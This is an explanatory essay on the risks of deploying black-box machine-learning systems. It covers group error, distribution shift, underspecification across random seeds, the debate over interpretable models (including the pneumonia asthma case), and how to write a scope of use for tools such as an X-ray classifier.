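# Deploying black-box systems with caution: bias, limited scope and brittleness

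## Why a good average does not settle whether to deploy

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it turns one into the other. The term now mostly refers to software that has learned its task from data, such as programs that read X-rays, transcribe speech or score loan applications.

A system can be a black box because it is too complex to understand or because its workings are kept secret. The large version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 340 million adjustable numbers. Anyone can download and inspect them, but doing so won't reveal the reason for any particular answer. A risk score, on the other hand, might simply add up six facts about a person, while the vendor refuses to disclose which six. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) identifies both complexity and secrecy as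 obstacles for governments that try to assess automated decision systems. A buyer can sometimes require disclosure in the contract, but disclosure would not make a model as complex as BERT understandable. People disagree about whether opacity is a fault in itself, but even those who tolerate it have to decide how much to rely on a test score.

### Where the average comes from

Suppose a developer wants software that sorts chest X-rays into those with a medical finding and those without. The developer collects 100,000 X-rays, each labelled with the right answer. In training, an automatic procedure gives the model an example, compares its answer with the right one, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error a little, and repeats this many times. A model with enough internal numbers can memorise its examples, so a high score on them is little evidence that it will do well on new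 X-rays. The developer therefore sets aside some of the X-rays at random before training, perhaps 10,000, as a held-out test set, and scores the finished model on those. The model's average performance is the share of the test set it gets right or, where the output is a quantity such as a temperature, the mean size of its errors.

Some notation makes the later comparisons easier. Let x be an input, y the right answer and f(x) the system's answer. Let ℓ be the penalty for a case: 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let P be the mix of cases from which the data came, and let E mean "the average over". Then:

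average error = E over P of ℓ(f(x), y)

The held-out cases are a random sample from P, so if there are enough of them, the system's error rate on them is a good estimate of how often it will be wrong on future cases from the same mix.

*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) describes held-out testing as a way to compare data and training methods, and argues that it offers no guarantee about behaviour in deployment. The average test score gives every case the same weight, so rare kinds of case hardly affect it. It also gives every error the same weight, so for a self-driving car, misclassifying a can on the street counts as much as misclassifying a pedestrian. Tan and colleagues add that held-out accuracy is informative about deployment only if conditions there match the training data, which they often don't.

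### Three other quantities

If the X-ray system is 99% accurate on 95% of patients and 70% accurate on the other 5%, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.9755, or about 97.6%. Out of 10,000 patients, it gets 245 wrong, and 150 of those errors are among the 500 patients in the smaller group. A hospital that sees only the overall accuracy can't tell this system from one that errs about equally often on all patients.

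What the hospital needs in order to spot the problem is the error within a group, g:

error in group g = E over P of ℓ(f(x), y), counting only cases in g

In the example, the error rate is 30% for the small group and 1% for everyone else. A system has a systematic bias when its errors fall repeatedly on the same group or kind of case, or in the same direction. The overall error rate sets only a loose limit on a small group's error rate, which cannot exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of cases. With an overall error rate of 2.45%, a group that makes up 5% of patients could have an error rate anywhere from zero to 49%, and a group that makes up 2% could get a wrong answer every time. Improving the average may not help these patients either. An update that raised accuracy from 99% to 99.6% for the majority and lowered it from 70% to 62% for the minority would raise overall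 accuracy to 97.7%, so a team that tracked only overall accuracy would ship it.

Now move the system to a different hospital. The cases there follow a different mix, Q, and what counts is the expected error under Q:

error after the move = E over Q of ℓ(f(x), y), where Q differs from P

Replacing P with Q can change the result substantially. If the small group makes up half the patients at the new hospital, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 84.5%, even though the software is the same. This is a mild example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use, because accuracy within each group is unchanged. A new scanner that produces images unlike any in the training set could change accuracy within each group too. In that case the old average sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, since Q may consist largely of cases that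 P never contained.

Brittleness, the tendency to fail after a change that should not alter the right answer, calls for a different sort of formula. Let N(x) be the set of permitted changes to an input, meaning every version of it that ought to receive the same answer: the same X-ray slightly noisier, the same question with a typing error. Then:

worst-case error = E over P of the largest ℓ(f(x′), y) for any x′ in N(x)

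A case now counts as wrong if the system gets even one permitted version of it wrong. As long as N(x) includes the original input, the worst-case error cannot be lower than the average error, and it can be as high as 100%. If one in ten of the X-rays that the system gets right has a permitted version that it gets wrong, worst-case accuracy is 87.8%, down from an average of 97.6%. How much that matters depends on where the inputs come from. Random noise in a scanner will seldom produce the one bad version, but a fraudster who searches for it may well find it. An input that someone has searched for or built in this way is called an adversarial input.

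### Whether better averages bring everything else along

One reasonable argument for relying on the average is that, across many image benchmarks, models with higher held-out accuracy also tend to be more accurate on data from elsewhere. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. If it held everywhere, a buyer could pick the model with the best average and expect it to do best on other data too.

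Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on subsets of new data. For chest X-rays, they used 1,800 models trained on four collections of images and tested them on a fifth. Across the whole fifth collection, accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on images from the original four, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then searched for a subset on which the relation reversed, and found one containing 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, or roughly three-quarters. The correlation on that subset was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on these images.

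The search was designed to find such a subset, so the result shows that one exists but not how often a real hospital would see a similar patient population. The subset's size also varies a lot. On a benchmark for recognising objects in sketches, the largest reversed subset covered only 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues did confirm the reversal on models not used in the search, and they found that random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense, in that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, made a stronger claim in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of new data. A negative correlation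 doesn't by itself show that the top model comes last, only that models with better averages tend to do worse on the subset. But that tendency is enough reason not to choose a model on its average alone.

### Equal scores, different systems

A system with a good average can still do badly in other respects. The average also may not determine which system the developer has built, since systems that behave differently can have the same average.

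Training involves arbitrary choices. The model's internal numbers typically start at random values, and the examples arrive in random order. A single number, the seed, controls this randomness, so changing it produces a different model even when the data and code stay the same. If many of these models do equally well on the held-out test set, the developer can't use the test to choose between them and ends up with whichever one the seed produced. That is harmless if the models all work in the same way. But if some of them rely on different features of the input, their predictions will start to differ as soon as those features stop occurring together.

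*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the name "underspecified" to training procedures that can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Its simplest illustration is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, the case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. Values of β = 0.4 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts about 30%. More data from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them.

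Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a model relying on a misleading pattern in its training data. One system for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so using them would improve the held-out score, and a retrained copy would probably have the same defect. Underspecification produces copies with different defects, because nothing in the data favours one copy over another.

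To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models repeatedly, changing only the seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out score, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Scores on the original photographs did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

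In the other experiment, which concerned bias, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to, using five runs of the initial training and 20 runs of the final stage for each. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to someone with a named profession, and in which the wording alone determined whether it did. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers followed the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Earlier work comparing entirely different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the random seed mattered about as much as changing the design. The models that relied more on gender stereotypes were not noticeably more accurate.

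Both networks are obsolete, and their accuracy figures don't show what current systems can do. Later work suggests that the effect persists in newer systems, with some qualifications.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers and found that the differences between copies trained with different random seeds are mostly luck on ordinary test sets. The copies that did best on one half of the test images were barely better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated the true standard deviation between ImageNet copies at 0.034 percentage points, which no user would notice. On sketches of the same objects, it was 0.257 points. That variation is real and several times larger, but still much smaller than in the pixelation result, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the kind of shift.

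Models with nearly identical average scores on one dataset can perform very differently on another. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times with different random seeds. The six copies' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out audiobook recordings, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, another public collection. The copy with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the copies. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

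Language models show the same thing, though less neatly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which score a language model's replies in place of human judges. They trained 25 at each of several sizes, and those of the same size had nearly equal held-out accuracy. Yet two reward models from different initial training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate summaries was best. Combining the scores of several reward models helped, except where all of them made the same mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three copies of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. One copy left out the requested answer line in 3% of cases and another in 41%. Their accuracy also varied, by 7.7 points, so they did not have equal averages. The language and length of their reasoning hardly varied,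 which suggests that training can firmly determine some behaviours while leaving others to chance.

A stress test result applies only to the copy of the model that was tested. If the vendor retrains the system, the earlier stress tests no longer cover what the buyer is running, even if the vendor reports the same held-out accuracy.

### Why it matters that nobody can read the reasons

When people can read a system's rules, experts can judge it by inspection as well as by testing. A dermatologist who saw a written rule that ink around a mole indicates cancer would reject it without a test. With a black box, someone has to suspect that the system relies on the ink and then find pictures without ink to test it on. Knowing where the training data came from helps a little, as does a record of use elsewhere, but when no one knows why a system has worked so far, the evidence that it will keep working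 comes mainly from tests.

D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. Critics had asked whether it relied on patients' physiology or on hospital routine, such as the hour at which staff order blood tests. Nobody could settle this by inspecting the model, so the researchers shifted the times in the records, removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, and watched how the predictions changed. After these changes, two copies of the model that differed only in random seed reversed their decisions at largely different points in patients' records. The average score gave no reason to remove time information, but when the team retrained the model without it in a preliminary experiment, the held-out score was just as good.

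## Choosing between a black box and a model people can read

The researchers who studied the kidney model couldn't read it, so they had to work out from the outside what it relied on. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by building a model people can read. A buyer should therefore ask whether a system needs to be a black box before asking how to test it.

A readable model, which researchers usually call interpretable, is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. It might be a short list of if-then rules or a points score like those doctors add up at the bedside. Whether a model counts as readable depends on the field and the reader, and some models are only partly readable.

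### The case for a readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about things like bail, parole and medical care should rest on readable models, and that the loss of accuracy is often close to nothing. One of the main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with the following model, which an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

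- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the whole model. On the Broward County data, it wrongly predicts arrest about as often as COMPAS does, and misses arrests about as often too. It also needs far less data entry. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, a 130-item form has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

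The algorithm, called CORELS, searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, another rule goes in only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

Why should such a short model do as well as anything else? Rudin's answer starts from the same fact that made underspecification a worry. Take all the models whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

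error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

If many different models are compatible with the data, at least one of them is probably simple. That is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin only suspects that data are often compatible with many models. A readable model that matches a black box on average may still treat particular groups differently, for the reasons given in the last section.

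Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations attached, but a readable model did just as well. These comparisons all date from 2018 or earlier, and they provide little evidence about free text or about speech, which no one transcribes with a handful of rules.

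Images fall somewhere in between. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks such hybrids are more promising for medicine than very simple models, because nearly all recent advances in medicine have come from deep learning (training networks with many layers). But a person who can see which parts such a network matched may not be able to follow how it measured the match.

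A common compromise is to keep the black box and add a second program that explains its answers. Rudin objects that if the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two work the same way. ProPublica, a news organisation, approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But because age and criminal record are correlated with race, a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Whether COMPAS makes more errors against one group is a separate question.

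For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the answer. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a husky, one for the answer "husky" and one for "flute". Grote reports a more worrying result from Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some kinds of map often changed little when the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so such maps can't show the user much about what the network learned.

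### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. London argued that patients need treatments that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", because using a less accurate system when a more accurate one is available harms some patients' health.

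Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London therefore argues that hospitals should test a system as they test a drug, and use it only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate.

I find the comparison with drugs persuasive as an argument against banning black boxes outright, but it is a weaker guide to how much a trial proves. Grote points out that a drug's effect often carries over from the trial to ordinary use, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or the patients are different.

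Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma also think that trust can rest on evidence from outside the model, but they look for more than trial results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, call their position computational reliabilism. As Grote lists them, the signs of reliability are:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the software does what its designers intended and that its outputs agree with real data
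- robustness analysis, which looks at whether results hold up when conditions or assumptions vary
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, on the part of those who build and assess the system

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts a longer list into three types. The first covers technical performance, including error rates, data handling and tolerance of new conditions. The second is the system's connection to established science. The third is scrutiny by others, through replication, debate and further testing. For example, BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical knowledge for new uses of existing drugs, flagged the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and its proponents accepted limits on its use.

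Durán's best example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán rightly rejects the system anyway. It has the first type of sign but lacks the second, because nothing in the study of crime supports inferring criminality from the distance between someone's eyes. Durán grants that a defender of explanation methods could reach a similar verdict by looking at which features the network used.

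A buyer can use these lists to decide which documents to ask for, but they don't set a passing standard. Grote complains that the conditions are too vague to apply, and Durán concedes that the theory doesn't settle how to weigh the signs when they conflict. The definition of reliability is also a problem, because Durán calls a system reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, which sounds a lot like a good average. In *Beyond Transparency*, the published version of the same work, Durán (2026) acknowledges a related objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that errors too rare to affect the statistics can still be serious. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify a doctor acting on the output.

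Hatherley and colleagues answer London on his own ground, which is patients' health. An accurate prediction helps nobody until someone acts on it well, and doctors may ignore or misread a system they can't understand. Suppose that doctors alone are right 85% of the time. A black box is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 30% of cases. A readable model is right 92% of the time, and they follow it in 80%. If the choice to follow has nothing to do with how hard the case is, the results are:

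with the black box: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 88.0%

with the readable model: 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 90.6%

These numbers are invented, and other numbers would favour the black box. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate but readable model may sometimes serve patients better. To find out whether it does, a hospital has to measure how well doctors and the system perform together.

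### The pneumonia model that ranked asthmatics as low risk

Both sides of this dispute cite a mid-1990s project in which American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input and adds up the results.

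Another team member's method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This is medically backwards, but it was true in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

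Nobody saw the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks had learned it too, since they had trained on similar data and were more accurate. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, for instance by removing that input and retraining, but they worried about patterns they hadn't thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but which they could repair by changing one weight.

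About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a more flexible readable model. It has the form

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each pair of inputs has a heat map. The log odds express a probability p as the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the baseline is −2.2, a patient for whom every other term is zero has a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the log odds, which raises the risk to about 13.6%.

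The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods that combine many decision trees. This comparison didn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the readable model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model scored 0.7833 and the best black box 0.7835.

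The asthma term was there again, and the other curves showed more problems. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the records contained no values between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. Risk also seemed to fall after the age of 100, where the data included hardly any patients.

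So, was this a hidden fault that people found by looking inside? Or was it a correct prediction that someone was about to put to the wrong use? The difference is easier to see if we write down the two quantities involved:

what the model learned: P(death | this patient, usual care)

what the hospital needed: P(death | this patient, sent home)

Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% correctly estimates the risk with intensive care but dangerously underestimates the risk at home. The same problem affects every patient in the data, because everyone's outcome depended on some treatment. On this reading, the error lay in the choice of question, and carefully stating what the data could answer would have exposed it before anyone trained a model.

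Caruana largely agrees about the facts. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Durán describes the problem as a mismatch of assumptions, because doctors expected predictions based on everyone receiving the same care.

I think the second reading is right about what went wrong, and the first is right about how people noticed. Ordinary held-out testing would not have caught the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern would have raised the model's score. Someone who asked what would happen to patients sent home would have seen the general danger, but the researchers learned from reading the rules that asthmatics were the ones at risk.

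Setting the asthma term to zero, or drawing in a positive value by hand, only replaces a misleading number with a doctor's judgement, and there are no records of untreated asthmatics to check that judgement against. The case also suggests that a buyer who has chosen a black box can still have someone train a readable model on the same data and look through it. The rules that exposed the asthma problem came from a model that the project never intended to be its most accurate. Reading such a model won't reveal everything the black box has learned, but it may well reveal problems in the data.

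### Whether people catch more errors when they can see inside

Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images, and says this would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even a black box with explanations. Experiments give some reason to doubt that people would always notice such a problem.

Grote cites a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that people struggle to spot mistakes even in simple readable models. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models were functionally identical, but the experiments varied how many inputs participants saw and whether they saw how the model calculated its price. People who saw a model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those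 estimates more closely. People who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

The participants were ordinary people pricing apartments, so the result may not carry over to doctors. The medical evidence that Grote reviews is mixed. In a 2020 study, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues found that medical students learned from saliency maps to look at signs they would otherwise have missed. But in that study and several others, faulty computer diagnoses misled clinicians. The 2020 study also did not settle whether explanations reduce diagnostic errors.

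The pneumonia case is consistent with these findings because its readers had a different task. They were specialists who examined the whole model before anyone used it and had time to ask why a curve had a strange shape, while participants in the apartment experiments made one estimate after another. A hospital shouldn't expect busy staff to catch a readable model's errors just because its workings are displayed to them. Having a few experts go through the model before launch is more useful.

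Even experts can lack the patience to check every part of a readable model. The hospital-readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues didn't try to present all of them. They examined three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Every term was readable, but they could easily have missed a fault that affected some other kind of patient.

### Readable models can fail in the same ways

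A readable model can still be biased. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a points score to predict which prisoners would violate parole, and being a "recent immigrant" counted against them. Anyone could see this on the page, which made it easy to challenge. Other biases can't be seen by reading the model. The Broward County rules don't include race, but prior offences are correlated with it, so the rules could still make more errors about one group than another. Someone has to count the errors for each group to find out. A reader also can't tell from the rules whether the police arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour.

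Readable models also stop working outside their range. A reader can't tell from the four Florida rules whether they hold in Ohio, or in Florida ten years later. Reading a model does help when a gap in the data leaves a visible mark, as the missing heart rates did, but only for people who are allowed to see the model. Epic, a maker of hospital records software, kept its sepsis warning model secret, so outsiders couldn't read it even though it was simple in form.

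The rule list is brittle in that its prediction can change abruptly. For a man with no record, it changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday. For a 30-year-old with three prior offences, it is "no arrest", but it becomes "arrest" if a clerk types four instead of three. Because the rules are readable, a reviewer can list every such threshold in a few minutes and decide which ones need a second check, which nobody can do for a large neural network. Publishing the rules may also help people cheat. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement, so that people who raise their credit score become better borrowers. That seems fair for credit but less convincing for fraud detection, where the people studying the rules have no wish to improve.

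A readable model needs the same tests as a black box, but some of its faults, particularly absurd rules and sudden jumps in output, are much easier to find and fix.

### What should tip the choice

The choice depends on the stakes and the accuracy gap together. If a hospital makes 10,000 decisions a year and the black box is right one percentage point more often, choosing the readable model means 100 extra errors a year. That choice makes sense only if people expect that reading the model will prevent more harm than those errors cause. If the gap is a tenth of a point, there are 10 extra errors, and a single fault like the asthma rule could easily do more harm than those errors. When a system suggests films, mistakes do little harm, so the buyer can choose whichever model works best.

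The choice also depends on whether anyone will find out when the system is wrong. Anyone who listens to the recording can spot a speech transcriber's mistakes, so a black box can build up a record that deserves some trust. In other uses, the decision prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. A parole board never learns what a prisoner it kept inside would have done if released, and a hospital that admits every asthmatic never sees how they would have done at home. In these cases a long record of apparent success is much weaker evidence, and reading the model is one of the few checks left. When the stakes are also high, I would accept a fairly large loss of accuracy for a model people can read, partly because the accuracy figure may measure the wrong quantity.

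Choosing between a black box and a readable model requires knowing how much they differ in accuracy. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin's more modest proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A buyer can put this reporting requirement into a contract without waiting for a law.

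## Writing down what the system may be used for

London advised hospitals to use a system only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate. To follow this advice, someone has to define those tasks precisely enough that a tester can collect the right cases and a nurse can tell whether a given patient is covered. The resulting document, called the scope of use, lists the tasks, people, places and conditions for which an organisation approves a system.

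The organisation should define the system's scope in writing before testing begins. Suppose a system makes 50 errors on 500 test cases, one for each patient in ten groups of 50, and the two worst groups have 8 and 9 errors. If the team then removes those two groups from the scope, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.25% (33 errors in 400 cases), although the system hasn't changed. Even if the system were equally accurate on all ten groups, some would have had more errors by chance. Narrowing the scope after a test is sometimes sensible, but the team then needs fresh cases to measure the system's accuracy within the new scope.

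### A scope for an X-ray tool

Imagine a tool that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. A hospital might approve it like this:

- Decision: the tool flags images that may show lung cancer, and a radiologist reads those within one day instead of the usual seven. A radiologist still reads every image.
- Patients: outpatients aged 18 or over whose family doctor has asked for a chest X-ray.
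- Input: front-view images of standing patients from the hospital's two fixed X-ray machines, at full resolution, that have passed the radiographer's quality check.
- Place and period: the main site, from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028, or until the hospital replaces either machine.
- Excluded cases: images from portable machines, and patients with known lung cancer or earlier lung surgery.
- What happens to them: they join the ordinary seven-day queue with the label "not assessed", and the radiographer can still mark an image as urgent by hand.
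- Version: release 3.2, which flags any image that scores 0.30 or more.

Without the "not assessed" label, an image that the tool never processed would look the same on the radiologist's list as one in which it found nothing. The exclusions also mean that patients who are too ill to stand get no benefit from the tool, and if they make up a third of referrals, the hospital may decide that it isn't worth buying.

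Brochures often use a shorter statement, such as "The tool helps clinicians interpret chest X-rays." One tester could try the tool on standing outpatients and find that it catches 90% of cancers. Another could try it on portable images from the wards and find that it catches 70%. Both have tested chest X-rays, and both results are consistent with the statement. The statement also doesn't define a wrong answer, since "helps" could mean finding cancers, ruling them out or saving time. With the longer version, the hospital can draw a sample of eligible patients, check which of them had a confirmed cancer within a year, and count how many of those the tool flagged. It can also set a pass mark in advance, say 85% of cancers caught and no more than 15% of other patients flagged.

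The next step is to divide the scope into parts that a tester can cover. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) borrows a method from car brake testing. Engineers split speed into ranges, such as 30 to 80 km/h, assuming that any speed within a range will give the same test result. If 35 km/h and 72 km/h give different results, the range is too wide. For the X-ray tool, four age bands, two sexes and two machines make 16 combinations. Adding three levels of smoking history makes 48, and a test set with 200 cancers would then average about four per combination, too few to draw firm conclusions about any of them.

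Wiesbrock and Großmann want the test cases to be complete, meaning they cover every combination, and representative, meaning common combinations appear as often as they do in real life. These aims conflict when the test set is small. For example, a representative sample may contain no women under 40 with cancer, and a tester who adds some has to reweight the results before reporting an average.

### How driving, medicine and chemistry do it

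In automated driving, the scope of use is called the operational design domain. The engineering body SAE International defines it in its J3016 standard as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, including weather, geography, time of day and road features. For example, the first version of United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allowed a car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Because a car can leave those conditions during a journey, the regulation also requires it to prompt the driver to take over, and to slow down and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

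Medical regulators rely on the manufacturer's statement of a device's intended use. In 2018 the American regulator, the FDA, authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of this eye damage, and only photographs taken with one camera, the Topcon NW400. Using another camera was outside the intended use, even if its pictures looked just as good. But the statement of intended use mainly binds the seller. American doctors may generally use an authorised device in other ways if they judge that it suits a patient, so a hospital needs to write down its own scope, often a narrower one.

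Chemists have gone furthest in calculating a model's limits. Regulators use statistical models to predict properties such as a chemical's toxicity to fish from its structure, which can make some animal tests unnecessary. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, agreed on five principles for judging such models. One is "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions are reliable. Chemists usually work out this range from the training data.

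One common measure is leverage, which shows how far a new chemical lies from the centre of the training set, given how widely the training chemicals spread. Put the training data in a table X, with a row for each chemical and a column for each property the model uses, plus a column of ones for the model's constant term. Let x be the matching list of numbers for the new chemical. Then:

leverage h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

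usual warning value h* = 3p/n

Here p is the number of columns, including the column of ones, and n is the number of training chemicals. The average leverage of the training chemicals is always p/n, so the warning value is three times the average.

Take a model that uses one property, a score for how readily a chemical dissolves in fat, and ten training chemicals with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Their mean is 3, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 20. With a single property, the formula reduces to

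h = 1/10 + (score − 3)²/20

and the warning value is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. A new chemical with a score of 4 has a leverage of 0.15, well inside the limit. One with a score of 7 has a leverage of 0.9, so a chemist should treat its prediction as extrapolation. But a chemical with a score of 6 has a leverage of 0.55 and passes, although it lies outside the range of the training data.

Leverage can also miss a gap in the middle of the training data. If five of the training chemicals scored 1 and the other five scored 5, a new chemical with a score of 3 would have the lowest possible leverage, 0.1, despite resembling none of them. And because leverage is calculated only from the properties in the table, a chemical that is toxic because of an unusual atom may still have low leverage.

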